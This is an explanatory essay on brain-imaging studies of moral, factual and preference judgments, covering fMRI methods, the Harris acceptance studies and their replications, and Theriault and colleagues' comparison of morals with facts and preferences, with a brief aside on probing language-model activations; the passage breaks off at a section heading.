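# Moral and factual belief in the human brain, and what it implies for overlap in language models

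## Terms and methods needed to compare moral and factual judgment

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a moral judgment, such as the judgment that lying is wrong, is a belief about how things are or an attitude closer to liking and disliking. Neuroscientists have since used brain scans to study the question, with results that seem to conflict. UCLA Health's *Different areas of the brain respond to belief, uncertainty* reports that the neuroscientist Sam Harris and two co-authors found very similar brain activity when people accepted ethical and mathematical statements. *Examining Overlap in Behavioral and Neural Representations of Morals, Facts, and Preferences* (Theriault, Waytz and colleagues, 2017) reports that brain activity for moral claims overlaps with activity for preferences and not with activity for facts.

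Whether these results conflict depends on which conditions each team compared by subtraction and which question about morality the scans are meant to answer.

### Belief, meaning and moral facts

Discussions of whether morality is "objective" tend to conflate three questions. The psychological question is whether a person who judges that lying is wrong has a belief or something like disapproval. The semantic question is whether the sentence "Lying is wrong" can be true or false. The metaphysical question is whether there are any moral facts.

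Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from attitudes by direction of fit, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* does. A belief ought to match the world, so someone who believes it is dry outside when it is raining has made a mistake and should change the belief. Someone who wants dry weather when it is raining has made no mistake, and the mismatch is a reason to change the weather, if anything, rather than the desire.

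Cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. For a cognitivist, "Lying is wrong" ascribes a property to lying, just as "Lying is common" does, and is true if lying has that property. Non-cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are mainly attitudes such as approval, not beliefs. The philosopher A. J. Ayer held that "Lying is wrong" amounts to "Lying!!", where the exclamation marks show a special kind of disapproval, and so cannot be true or false.

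This classic form of non-cognitivism combines a claim about minds with a claim about language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* separates the two. Psychological non-cognitivism denies that moral sentences express beliefs, and semantic nonfactualism denies that they have truth conditions in any robust sense. Most non-cognitivists accept both claims, but some accept only one. Many current versions are also weaker than Ayer's, holding that a moral judgment primarily expresses an attitude but may also express a belief. A brain scan that found something belief-like in moral judgment would therefore be stronger evidence against Ayer's view than against these versions.

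The semantic question has its own evidence, which doesn't come from brain scans. Consider the sentence "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong." A person can sincerely say this without disapproving of lying, so "lying is wrong" cannot be an expression of disapproval here. Yet it seems to mean the same thing as it does on its own. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem, and it led later non-cognitivists to develop much more elaborate theories of meaning. Allan Gibbard, for instance, treats a moral judgment as ruling out certain combinations of facts and norms, so that the sentence keeps the same meaning in an "if" clause.

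A cognitivist need not believe in moral facts. Error theorists hold that moral judgments are beliefs and that all of them are false. These claims are compatible, just as a brain scan might show belief in someone who believes in ghosts without showing that ghosts exist.

Cognitivist subjectivism is the view that makes brain data hardest to interpret. On this view, to call an action right is to say that the speaker, or the speaker's society, approves of it, so the judgment is an ordinary belief about someone's attitudes. Theriault and colleagues use "subjectivist" both for people who think personal beliefs determine whether a moral claim is true and for people who think moral claims cannot be true or false. Cognitivism is compatible with the first position but not the second, so evidence that moral claims are "preference-like" is not yet evidence that they are not beliefs.

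### What an fMRI scanner measures

Both teams used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) explains how the signal arises. When neurons become more active they use more oxygen, and within about two seconds the local blood vessels supply more than they need. Blood flow rises by 30 to 50 percent, while oxygen use rises by only 10 to 15 percent. The extra blood flow carries away deoxygenated hemoglobin, the blood's oxygen carrier after it has released its oxygen. This molecule is weakly magnetic and disturbs the scanner's field, so the image brightens slightly where there is less of it. The change is typically 0.6 to 0.8 percent of the baseline brightness and peaks four to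 six seconds after the neural activity.

The scanner records brightness in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In the study by Theriault and colleagues, each voxel was 3 millimeters on a side, large enough to hold hundreds of thousands of neurons. fMRI can therefore show only a slow, faint trace of a judgment, pooled across many neurons.

The BOLD signal is a less dependable measure of neural activity than textbooks once implied. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, directly measured oxygen use alongside the BOLD signal while people did arithmetic or recalled events from their own lives. In about 40 percent of the voxels whose signal changed significantly, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. On average, oxygen use rose when the signal rose, but it did not reliably fall when the signal fell. The mismatch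 was especially common in the default mode network, a set of regions that tends to quiet down during demanding outside tasks and includes much of the medial prefrontal cortex. Studies of moral belief often report results in the medial prefrontal cortex, and a finding there that the signal fell less in one condition than in another deserves more caution than a finding that it rose.

In fMRI, researchers can interpret only differences between conditions. The raw brightness of a voxel depends on the tissue, the scanner and the person, and no level of it corresponds to "not thinking". *A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping* explains why rest is a poor baseline. Subtracting rest does not remove the effects of reading and general alertness, as the researcher wants, and nobody can control what a resting person is thinking about. A good comparison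 condition shares everything with the condition of interest except the one process under study. In practice no two conditions match that well, and much of the dispute over moral judgment is about what else differed.

Three brain regions come up repeatedly. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower part of the frontal lobes' inner surface, where the two hemispheres face each other. It is active in many tasks that involve value. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC) is the upper part of the same surface and is active when people think about other people. The dmPFC sites that Theriault and colleagues list are roughly four centimeters above their vmPFC sites, so the two regions are close but distinct. The temporoparietal junction is farther back, on the outer side of each hemisphere, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet a little above and behind the ear. It belongs, with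 the dmPFC and some other areas, to the theory of mind network, which responds when people think about what someone believes, wants or feels.

The vmPFC is hard to scan. Air in the sinuses distorts the nearby magnetic field, which can cause signal loss in the orbitofrontal cortex, next to the vmPFC and just above the eyes. A study may therefore miss activity there because the scanner picked up too little signal.

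### Contrasts, conjunctions and patterns

To compare a voxel's responses to different kinds of statements, researchers fit the equation Y = Xβ + ε to each voxel separately. Y is the voxel's signal over time. X is the signal expected from when each kind of statement appeared and how slowly blood responds. Each β measures how strongly one condition, such as one kind of statement, drove the voxel, and ε is noise. A contrast is a difference between βs, with a statistical test of whether it is larger than chance would produce.

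Two contrasts matter for moral belief. An acceptance contrast is activity when a person judges a statement true, minus activity when the person judges a statement false. Harris, Sheth and Cohen (2007), in *Functional Neuroimaging of Belief, Disbelief, and Uncertainty*, relied on this comparison. A content contrast is activity for one kind of statement minus activity for another kind, whatever the person's verdict, and Theriault and colleagues relied on that. Invented numbers for a single voxel make the difference plain:

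| | Judged true | Judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Moral statements | 7 | 5 |
| Factual statements | 4 | 2 |

In this voxel, the acceptance contrast is 7 − 5 = 2 for moral statements and 4 − 2 = 2 for factual ones, so accepting a moral claim looks the same as accepting a factual one. The content contrast is the moral average minus the factual average, 6 − 3 = 3, so moral claims look quite different from factual ones. The size of one contrast doesn't limit the size of the other. Adding 10 to both moral cells would raise the content contrast from 3 to 13 and leave the acceptance contrast at 2. The two studies could therefore both be right about the same patch of brain.

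A whole-brain analysis repeats the test at every voxel. *Introducing Alternative-Based Thresholding for Defining Functional Regions of Interest in fMRI* gives a figure of over 100,000 voxels, which at the usual 5 percent significance level would yield about 5,000 false positives by chance. To avoid these, researchers use much stricter thresholds, which miss real but modest effects. *An Antidote to the Imager's Fallacy* is named for the resulting error of treating a region absent from the final map as inactive. The region may have fallen just short of the threshold, or its signal may have been noisy. A report that two kinds of judgment share no brain regions could therefore reflect missed activity.

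Researchers can get around the problem by choosing a region of interest in advance and testing only there. They can outline the region by anatomical landmarks, but the same fold of cortex may not have the same function in two people. Many prefer a localizer, a short separate task that finds the region in each person. For the theory of mind network, Theriault and colleagues had participants read stories about false beliefs and matched stories about misleading photographs. They kept the voxels around the point where the belief stories produced a greater response than the photograph stories.

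A conjunction analysis looks for voxels where two contrasts both pass the threshold. Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, describe it as overlaying two thresholded maps and keeping the intersection. Their method does not require the contrasts to be independent, so a researcher may combine A minus C with B minus C. Theriault and colleagues did this with moral minus factual and preference minus factual. In the surviving voxels, moral claims and preferences each evoke a stronger response than facts. Moral claims might still evoke a much stronger response than preferences there, and the two responses might come from separate populations of neurons inside the same 3-millimeter voxel.

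Contrasts also reveal only where activity occurs, not what information a region carries, as Irving, King and LeBel (2026) explain in *From Contrasts to Representations*. Pattern analysis tries to address this by comparing the spatial pattern of activity within a region instead of its average level. Suppose three voxels respond to moral claims at 3, 1 and 2, and to facts at 1, 3 and 2. The average is 2 both times, so a contrast on the region's average finds no difference, even though the patterns are opposite. Theriault and colleagues split each person's data in half and tested whether the pattern for one kind of claim in one half was more similar to the pattern for the same kind in the other half than to the pattern for a different kind. If it is, the region's responses distinguish the two kinds.

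In cross-decoding, a researcher trains a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on one kind of material and tests it on another. *From the Brain to the Field* gives the example of training a classifier to tell painful heat from harmless warmth, then testing whether it also picks out social rejection. To study moral belief, a researcher would train it to tell accepted from rejected factual statements and test it on moral ones. Success would be better evidence of a shared code than overlapping areas of activity on a brain map, but it could still have a less interesting explanation, such as people pressing the same button for "true" in both cases.

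### Looking inside a language model

Researchers use similar methods to study language models. A language model is a neural network that breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to an fMRI contrast on these activations, testing whether each unit responds differently to stories that require reasoning about minds and to control stories that do not. The list of activations can also be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line through that space along which a property such as truth varies, so that true statements tend to land toward one end and false ones toward the other. To find a direction, researchers often train a probe, a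 simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. A typical probe multiplies each activation in the list a by a learned weight from the list w, adds up the results and a constant b, and labels the statement true if the total, w·a + b, is above zero. The weights then give a candidate direction. Because a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, researchers test for use with ablation, which means removing a component or a direction and checking what the model's output loses. Ablating a direction d of length one replaces a with a − (a·d)d, which erases the position along d and leaves everything else unchanged. Researchers cannot do anything this exact to a human brain, and the nearest substitute is to study people who have lost the relevant tissue to injury or disease.

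## Brain activity when people accept or reject a statement

The claim that accepting a moral statement and accepting a factual one involve similar brain activity comes from a single experiment, which Harris and colleagues published online in December 2007 and in the January 2008 issue of *Annals of Neurology*. In the accompanying editorial, *A neurology of belief*, Sacks and Hirsch (2008) called it the first study to look for the neural correlates of belief in general.

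The researchers scanned 14 adults, seven men and seven women, who read short statements through video goggles and pressed a button for "true", "false" or "undecidable". Participants worked at their own pace through three runs of about 100 statements each. The statements were mathematical, geographical, autobiographical, religious, ethical, semantic (about word meanings) or factual. After the scan, participants reviewed their answers, and the researchers excluded mistakes and any statement the person could not clearly judge.

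The researchers wrote the statements to be easy. Scientific American's *Adam's Maxim and Spinoza's Conjecture* gives examples, including the mathematical item "(2 + 6) + 8 = 16," the factual item "Eagles are common pets," and the ethical items "It is bad to take pleasure at another's suffering" and "Children should have no rights until they can vote." Almost nobody disputes the answer to either ethical item. A participant could judge such items by recognizing a familiar norm, without deliberating, so they are a weak test of whether moral judgment works like factual judgment.

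### What the true-minus-false comparison showed

Harris and colleagues pooled the answers from all seven categories before comparing them. Only one region, the vmPFC, produced more signal in "true" trials than in "false" trials, mostly on the left side. Several regions produced more signal in "false" trials, including the anterior insula on both sides (a fold of cortex that responds to taste, pain and disgust), the left inferior frontal gyrus (low on the side of the frontal lobe), the superior parietal lobule (near the top of the head) and the dorsal anterior cingulate (a strip on the brain's inner surface that often responds when possible answers compete). "Undecidable" trials produced more signal than "true" or "false" trials in the anterior cingulate, and less in the caudate, a deep structure that helps turn decisions into action.

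The vmPFC signal fell below baseline whether people judged statements true or false, but it fell less when they judged them true. A drop in the signal is an unreliable measure of neural activity in this region. The difference could come from rejecting statements as easily as from accepting them, because subtracting one condition from the other doesn't show which is responsible.

Response times make the contrast between "true" and "false" answers harder to interpret. People took 3.26 seconds on average to answer "true", 3.70 seconds to answer "false" and 3.66 seconds to answer "undecidable". The gap between "true" and "false" was small but highly statistically significant. Harris and colleagues connected it to the philosopher Baruch Spinoza's idea that understanding a statement already means accepting it, and that disbelief takes a further step. Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023) tested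 this idea directly in *Evidence for Spinozan “Unbelieving” in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*. They used a shell game to induce beliefs in 70 people and reported evidence for the extra step in the right inferior prefrontal cortex. If Spinoza was right, the difference in brain activity between "true" and "false" answers partly reflects the extra step of rejecting a statement.

The result could also arise because "false" was the harder answer, since harder tasks tend to lower the vmPFC signal. Harris and colleagues replied that effort is unlikely to explain their results, because "false" and "undecidable" answers took equally long and still produced different brain maps. This is a fair argument about "false" and "undecidable", but it is much weaker for "true" and "false", where response times did differ. The claim about moral belief depends on the difference between "true" and "false",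 and effort could still contribute to that difference.

The order of the statements may also have affected the results. The researchers grouped statements they expected people to call true into blocks of five to seven, with a few others mixed in to keep people alert, and did the same for false and undecidable ones. After four true statements in a row, a person may start to expect a fifth. The researchers analyzed each answer separately, but that does not remove this expectation.

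Harris and colleagues acknowledged several other limits. Their strict statistical thresholds may have hidden real activity elsewhere. They did not track eye movements. Before scanning, they had a general interest in the prefrontal cortex but no specific prediction. Signal loss also affected the gyrus rectus, a ridge on the underside of the frontal lobe where they found part of the effect. An effect detected despite a weak signal is probably sizable, but the scans could easily have missed smaller differences between kinds of statement there.

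The researchers set out to find what all beliefs share, and by their own account, their method could not detect differences between types of belief. For ethics, this is the study's most important limit.

### Whether ethical and mathematical acceptance looked the same

The claim about ethics rests on a few secondary brain maps. Harris and colleagues reported that some individual categories showed a pattern like the pooled one, and that ethical belief resembled mathematical belief. They suggested that the difference between belief and disbelief can be independent of a statement's content and the feelings attached to it. Harris put it more strongly in the UCLA Health announcement, saying that evaluating mathematical, ethical and factual statements requires very different kinds of processing, but accepting or rejecting them may be "content-neutral". His view is therefore compatible with finding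 different brain activity when moral and factual statements are compared directly.

The pooled result is weak evidence about ethical statements, which were about one-seventh of the material. If accepting a statement raised the vmPFC signal by 2 units in each of the six other categories and not at all in ethics, the average would still be about 1.7 units, and the pooled map would look much the same.

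The separate ethical map addresses the question, but with little data. Three runs of 100 statements, spread evenly over seven categories, give about 43 per category. If each person's answers were split evenly among the three options, the ethical comparison used about 14 accepted and 14 rejected statements per person. The study had only 14 participants.

Two maps can also look alike when the underlying effects differ in size. Suppose the acceptance contrast in the vmPFC is 2.0 for mathematical statements and 1.4 for ethical ones, each with a standard error of 0.7. Both are at least two standard errors above zero, so both maps would show a spot there. If the errors are independent, the difference between the contrasts is 0.6 with a standard error of √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 1. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to 2.6, so the data are compatible with identical effects and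 with an ethical effect less than half the size of the mathematical one.

Harris and colleagues did not report the proper test, which is the interaction (ethical true − ethical false) − (mathematical true − mathematical false). A result near zero would support the claim of similarity only if the confidence interval were narrow, and with so few trials it would not have been. The resemblance between their maps reasonably suggests similarity, and a larger study could have confirmed it.

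### Christians, nonbelievers and the same sentences

The follow-up had a better design. Harris, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief*, scanned 15 committed Christians and 15 nonbelievers and wrote their statements in groups of four:

| Statement | Christians | Nonbelievers |
|---|---|---|
| The Biblical God really exists. | true | false |
| The Biblical God is a myth. | false | true |
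| Santa Claus is a myth. | true | true |
| Santa Claus really exists. | false | false |

In most studies of this kind, true and false statements also differ in other ways. The false ones may be stranger, for example, or use rarer words. Here, half of the participants accepted the religious statements that the other half rejected, so the wording of those statements can't explain an effect that appears in both groups.

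To study firm belief and disbelief, the researchers tested candidate statements online, with about 5,000 people answering each, and kept only those that reliably drew the strongest possible rating. They also excluded seven people whose answers in the scanner did not fit their group, including a supposed nonbeliever who agreed with 43 percent of the Christian statements. They had planned this exclusion in advance and never analyzed those scans. The result therefore applies to firm conviction, in people about 22 years old on average, and may not hold for the weaker beliefs common outside a laboratory.

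The vmPFC effect replicated in both groups and for both kinds of statement. The signal was higher for "true" than for "false", again because it dropped more for "false". "False" answers again took longer, at 3.95 seconds compared with 3.70 for "true".

The 2008 study did not control for response time, and this one mostly doesn't either, although the researchers added response time to the statistical model. They orthogonalized the response-time term with respect to the four conditions (religious true, religious false, nonreligious true and nonreligious false), which means they first removed from it everything the conditions could predict, including the fact that false trials were slower on average. In ordinary regression, adding a term that is orthogonal to the conditions leaves the condition estimates unchanged. The term can account for trial-to-trial noise, but it cannot remove any of the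 difference between "true" and "false" that comes from slower answers, so slowness remains a possible explanation in this study as well.

Comparing religious with nonreligious statements gave very different results from comparing true with false ones. Religious statements produced more signal in the precuneus and posterior cingulate (both toward the back of the brain's inner surface), the anterior cingulate, the anterior insula and the ventral striatum, a deep region that responds to reward. Nonreligious statements produced more signal in left-hemisphere areas that support memory, including the hippocampus. These differences were also statistically clearer. The strongest religious-minus-nonreligious peak had a Z score (roughly the number of standard errors between the difference and zero) of 6.38, compared with 4.42 for the vmPFC peak for true minus false.

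One of the peaks for nonreligious minus religious statements was also in the vmPFC, a little under three centimeters behind the peak for acceptance. Whether a person accepts a statement and what the statement is about can both affect activity in the region researchers call the vmPFC, but in different parts of it.

For religious statements, the two groups also differed in some regions. The nonbelievers' acceptance contrast minus the Christians' is (NT − NF) − (CT − CF), where N and C stand for nonbelievers and Christians, and T and F for their "true" and "false" answers. This rearranges to (NT + CF) − (NF + CT). Nonbelievers answering "true" and Christians answering "false" were responding to the same sentences, the ones that contradict Christian doctrine. The group difference may therefore reflect a shared reaction to blasphemy rather than a difference in how the groups believe, and Harris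 and colleagues favored that reading. A study of moral disagreement that compared liberals with conservatives, for example, would face the same ambiguity.

The link between disbelief and disgust held up less well. In 2009 the insula was more active for statements judged false than for those judged true only when the researchers loosened their threshold, and this result did not survive their correction for chance clusters. One of the two regions that did survive was in the left postcentral gyrus, which registers touch on the right side of the body. Its activity might only reflect which finger pressed the button, though Harris and colleagues did not explain it.

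The 2009 study is indirect evidence about morality because it included no ethical category. "The Biblical God really exists" is a claim about what exists, however strongly people feel about it. A non-cognitivist about ethics can accept that religious conviction is ordinary belief and still hold that "lying is wrong" expresses something other than belief. The study does show that the acceptance effect extends to contested and emotional subjects, and moral claims are often both.

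### Certainty as a rival explanation

Howlett and Paulus (2015), in *The Neural Basis of Testable and Non-Testable Beliefs*, did not find the effect. They showed 56 statements, each introduced by "I believe", to 14 adults aged 20 to 26. Half were testable, such as "Hamsters are more common as pets than Turtles", and half were not, such as "There is life after death". Participants chose among "Definitely", "Possibly", "Possibly Not" and "Not at all".

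This scale let the researchers group the same answers in two ways. To study acceptance, they compared "Definitely" and "Possibly" with "Possibly Not" and "Not at all". To study certainty, they compared "Definitely" and "Not at all" with the two middle answers.

No region was more active when people accepted a statement than when they rejected it. Rejection produced more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate, in a cluster of only seven voxels, and in the precuneus. Certainty had a much broader effect. When people were sure that a statement was true or false, activity was higher in the medial prefrontal cortex, the caudate, the posterior cingulate and an area near the temporoparietal junction. The medial prefrontal clusters were above the site in the Harris studies, the nearest by about two centimeters.

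This suggests another explanation for the 2008 result. Harris and colleagues never asked participants how sure they were. If participants were surer of the statements they accepted than of those they rejected, the researchers could have mistaken a brain response to certainty for a response to belief.

The 2015 study's failure to replicate the earlier findings is weak evidence against them, though. The study had a fifth as many statements as the 2008 experiment, and people accepted 64 percent of them, which leaves about 36 accepted and 20 rejected per person. Howlett and Paulus noted that this imbalance could have hidden an effect. They also chose obscure testable statements so that people couldn't rely on memory. The most common answer was "Possibly", at 44 percent, and someone who answers "Possibly" to "Bolivia has a greater GDP than Ethiopia" is mostly guessing. The Harris studies compared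 firm belief with firm disbelief, while much of the 2015 comparison was between guesses. Howlett and Paulus suggested that the different answer options could explain the different results.

The distinction between testable and non-testable statements is closer to the one between facts and morals, but still not very close. Only about three of the 28 non-testable statements concern what is good or important, among them "The most important thing in life is to be good". Most are about God, souls and fate, and one is "Everything has come about through evolution". Content again made more difference than verdict, since the two kinds of statement differed in 30 clusters, compared with seven for acceptance. Testable statements produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the upper side of the frontal lobe that helps hold and manipulate information. They also took longer,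 6.1 seconds compared with 3.9. Non-testable statements produced more activity in areas involved in word meaning.

The insula was more active when people were certain about a non-testable statement and less active when they were certain about a testable one. Howlett and Paulus thought this might be the neural correlate of a "gut feeling". The result suggests that conviction with and without evidence may differ in the brain, even though both produced more activity than doubt in the medial prefrontal cortex and the other regions they share.

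### Replications since 2015

The best evidence on certainty comes from a group at the Central Institute of Mental Health in Mannheim, Germany, which has tested the acceptance contrast twice. *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* (Bruns, Scholz and colleagues, 2025) describes both experiments. In the first, which Martin Gerchen and colleagues published in 2024, people had to judge factual, political, religious, conspiracy and superstitious statements "true" or "false", then separately rate how certain they were. The researchers also separated reading from deciding. The vmPFC effect appeared again and was stronger during the decision. The strongest effect in the experiment was in the dmPFC, whose activity rose as people became less certain.

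In the 2025 experiment, 27 people judged 120 statements about personality traits, such as "I am lazy". The statements were about the participant, a close friend or relative, or Angela Merkel, the former German chancellor. Each statement appeared quickly, one word at a time. The "yes" and "no" buttons swapped sides at random, so people could not prepare a finger movement while reading. Across all three kinds of statement, the vmPFC signal again fell less for accepted statements than for rejected ones. The peak was about 12 millimeters from the one Harris and colleagues reported in 2009, which is close for this kind of imaging.

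The two Mannheim experiments count against certainty as the explanation for the vmPFC difference. In 2025, people were surer of the statements they accepted (75 percent certain on average, against 70 percent for those they rejected), but in 2024 they were surer of the ones they rejected. The vmPFC difference should have reversed too if certainty had produced it, but it ran in the same direction both times. In both experiments, uncertainty was also linked to activity in a separate region, the dmPFC. *Neural Convergence of Graded Belief and Binary Belief Uncertainty* reports the same dmPFC link in another 29 people, who rated how much they believed 16 conspiracy claims.

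The 2025 effect appeared while people read the statement and not while they decided, whereas the 2024 work emphasized the decision. Bruns and colleagues suggest that people can judge three-word statements while reading them, which is plausible but was proposed after the fact. They also did not rate how flattering each trait was. People tend to accept flattering descriptions of themselves, and the vmPFC responds to things people value, so some of the acceptance effect may have been a response to flattery.

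The 2025 data also show why claiming that two kinds of belief differ takes as much care as claiming that they match. When each kind of statement was tested separately, only statements about the self showed a significant acceptance effect, but the interaction test found no significant difference between the three kinds. The separate results are therefore not good evidence that the vmPFC handles beliefs about oneself and not beliefs about Merkel. Bruns and colleagues attributed the patchy maps partly to low statistical power, and did not claim that belief about other people works differently.

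Here too, brain activity differed more with what a statement was about than with whether people accepted or rejected it. Comparing statements about the self with statements about others gave a main cluster of 3,523 voxels, compared with 224 for accepted minus rejected statements. Cluster size is a crude measure, but the 2009 and 2015 studies showed the same imbalance.

The recent paper *Neural correlates of conspiracy beliefs during information evaluation* reports more vmPFC and dmPFC activity in people prone to conspiracy theories when they judged conspiracy claims. Because this result compares groups of people, it can't show how one person's brain activity differs between accepting a claim and rejecting one.

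The general acceptance effect in the vmPFC has therefore held up reasonably well. Two research groups have each found it twice, with different statements and ways of answering, and the one experiment that clearly failed to find it had few trials and many half-hearted answers. The comparison between ethics and mathematics has not been repeated, because none of the later experiments gave ethical statements their own category.

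In *Single trial decoding of belief decision making from EEG and fMRI data*, Douglas, Lau and colleagues (2013) trained classifiers to tell from 14 people's scans whether each person had just accepted or rejected a statement. The statements came from the same categories as in the 2008 study, including ethics, and the classifiers were right 80 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the algorithm. Those figures may be too high, because the researchers kept only trials in which a person had given the same answer at least twice in a row, then divided the trials at random between training and testing. Neighboring trials with overlapping blood responses could therefore end up in both sets. The researchers also merged all the categories before training, so the results don't show whether a classifier trained only on arithmetic would have sorted the ethical statements just as well or no better than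 chance.

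## Brain activity for moral claims compared with facts and preferences

Other researchers have mostly compared moral statements with other kinds of statements, regardless of whether participants agreed with them. Since the earliest of these studies, brain activity for moral claims has differed from activity for factual claims.

### Early comparisons of moral and factual sentences

In *Frontopolar and anterior temporal cortex activation in a moral judgment task*, Moll, Eslinger and Oliveira-Souza (2001) scanned ten adults as they listened to short sentences with their eyes closed. Half the sentences were moral, such as "We break the law when necessary", and half were factual, such as "Stones are made of water". A new sentence came every eight seconds, and people silently judged each one "certo" or "errado", Portuguese for "right" and "wrong".

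Moral sentences produced more activity than factual ones in the frontopolar cortex (the foremost part of the frontal lobes), the medial frontal gyrus on the lobes' inner surface, and the right anterior temporal lobe. Participants also rated the moral sentences as much more emotional. When the researchers controlled for those ratings, the frontal difference hardly changed, but the temporal difference shrank considerably. Emotion may therefore explain some of the temporal difference, but probably not the frontal one.

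The difference in brain activity isn't explained by how often people judged the sentences right or wrong, either. On average, they judged 12 moral sentences right and 18 wrong, compared with 13 and 18 for the factual ones. The researchers did not compare sentences judged right with sentences judged wrong, so their results don't show whether brain activity differs between accepting and rejecting a claim.

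The researchers chose "certo" (right) and "errado" (wrong) because these words can carry a moral sense that "true" and "false" lack. This makes the task ambiguous. Someone who hears "We break the law when necessary" might judge whether people do this, which is a factual judgment about a moral topic, or whether they should.

In 2003 Hauke Heekeren and colleagues reported a similar comparison with a different control. Volunteers made ethical decisions about some sentences and decisions about the meaning of others. The ethical decisions produced more activity in the vmPFC, the temporal poles and the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a groove next to the temporoparietal junction.

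Comparing only moral and factual sentences can't show whether a difference in brain activity is due to morality. "Stealing is wrong" differs from "Stones are made of water" in being both a moral claim and an evaluation. In 2017, Theriault and colleagues added evaluations that aren't moral to the comparison, such as "Rock music is pleasing to the ear."

### How people rated the claims

Theriault and colleagues started from the idea that subjective claims depend on minds. Whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla depends on what the speaker likes, so evaluating that claim, unlike the claim that two and two make four, means thinking about somebody's mental state. They reasoned that if people treat moral claims as subjective, those claims should engage the theory of mind network much as preferences do.

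The researchers wrote 72 claims, 24 each about facts, morals and preferences, and matched them loosely by topic. The set on air travel consists of a fact about how wings lift a plane, the moral claim "It is irresponsible for airlines to risk the safety of their passengers" and a complaint about going through airport security. Each kind included six claims that most people would accept, six that most would reject and 12 with no strong consensus. The researchers deliberately left out controversial issues such as abortion and same-sex marriage, so the findings may not extend to the moral questions people argue about most.

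In Study 1, 68 adults recruited online rated how far each claim was about facts, about morals and about preferences, on three separate scales from 1 to 6. Some earlier surveys, which mostly found that people treat morality as fairly objective, had made participants choose between "true", "false" and "opinion". With separate scales, a claim could score high on two at once, and moral claims did:

| Kind of claim | Fact-like | Moral-like | Preference-like |
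|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 5.46 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Morals | 2.11 | 4.82 | 4.21 |
| Preferences | 1.57 | 1.21 | 5.68 |

The researchers used a statistical model that treats the 24 moral claims as a sample from all the moral claims they might have written, so that the results could generalize beyond the exact sentences used. Moral claims were still clearly more preference-like than fact-like, but the evidence that they were more moral-like than preference-like was only just significant (p = .043). A second set of claims, adapted from a standard questionnaire on moral values, was also more preference-like than fact-like for both liberals and conservatives.

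The ratings are limited evidence about metaethics because participants were asked what a statement is *about*. A person might call "Private beaches are immoral" preference-like because it voices somebody's opinion, because people disagree about it, or because there is no truth of the matter. Only the last reason reflects the view that moral claims can't be true or false. A cognitivist subjectivist, who thinks moral claims are true or false depending on people's attitudes, could also give a high preference rating.

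### Activity for each kind of claim

Twenty-five people read the same claims in the scanner in Study 2. Each claim appeared for six seconds, then people had four seconds to rate their agreement on a four-point scale or answer "don't know", followed by a 12-second rest.

Theriault and colleagues then looked for activity that two kinds of claim shared relative to the remaining kind. There are three ways to do this:

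| Kinds compared | Baseline | Regions where both kinds exceeded the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Morals and preferences | Facts | dmPFC and vmPFC |
| Morals and facts | Preferences | None |
| Facts and preferences | Morals | Left middle frontal gyrus, superior parietal lobule on both sides |

They also measured activity in five regions that they had located in each person using the false-belief stories. The figures below are effect sizes. An effect size of 1 means that the average difference between two kinds of claim is as large as the typical spread around that average.

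| Region | Morals minus facts | Preferences minus facts | Morals minus preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| dmPFC | 1.71 | 1.41 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| vmPFC | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.40 (not significant) |
| Precuneus | 1.46 | 0.45 (not significant) | 1.01 |
| Right temporoparietal junction | 0.91 | 0.27 (not significant) | 0.63 |
| Left temporoparietal junction | 1.63 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The dmPFC best fits the description "preference-like", because moral claims and preferences both produced much more activity there than facts did, and the difference between them was small. The vmPFC is less clear, because a difference of 0.40 between moral claims and preferences would be easy to miss with data from only 20 people.

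The description does not fit the other three regions, the precuneus and the left and right temporoparietal junctions, where moral claims produced more activity than both preferences and facts. The researchers had expected preferences to produce the most activity, with morals somewhere between preferences and facts. In the right temporoparietal junction, activity for preferences did not differ reliably from activity for facts. Theriault and colleagues suggested that moral claims reveal more about a speaker than tastes do. For example, learning that someone approves of child labor changes a person's expectations of them more than learning that they dislike Monopoly.

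Pattern analysis gave similar results. In the dmPFC, the precuneus and the left temporoparietal junction, spatial patterns of activity distinguished morals from facts more accurately than morals from preferences. The method ignores a region's average level of activity, so this is separate evidence. In the vmPFC, where the acceptance effect appears, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

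The pattern result compares how much moral claims differ from preferences with how much they differ from facts, and other features of the sentences could produce it. Moral claims and preferences both use evaluative words such as "wrong" and "fun", while many of the facts are trivia about moons, sandals and apple varieties. Cross-decoding between preferences and morals would be a better test, but the researchers didn't try it.

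Half of the facts were ones that few people know, such as where the first waffle cone was made, and people gave most of their "don't know" answers to these. But lack of opinion is unlikely to explain why facts produced little activity, because the well-known facts produced slightly less activity than the obscure ones. Theriault, Waytz and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed the same scans in *Theory of mind network activity is associated with metaethical judgment*, and their supplement, *Experimental Stimuli and best linear unbiased predictors (BLUPs)*, gives an activity estimate for every claim. Averaged over the theory of mind regions other than the vmPFC, the estimate is −1.21 in standardized units for the 12 facts whose answers most people know and −1.02 for the 12 obscure ones.

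### What "no activity in common" means

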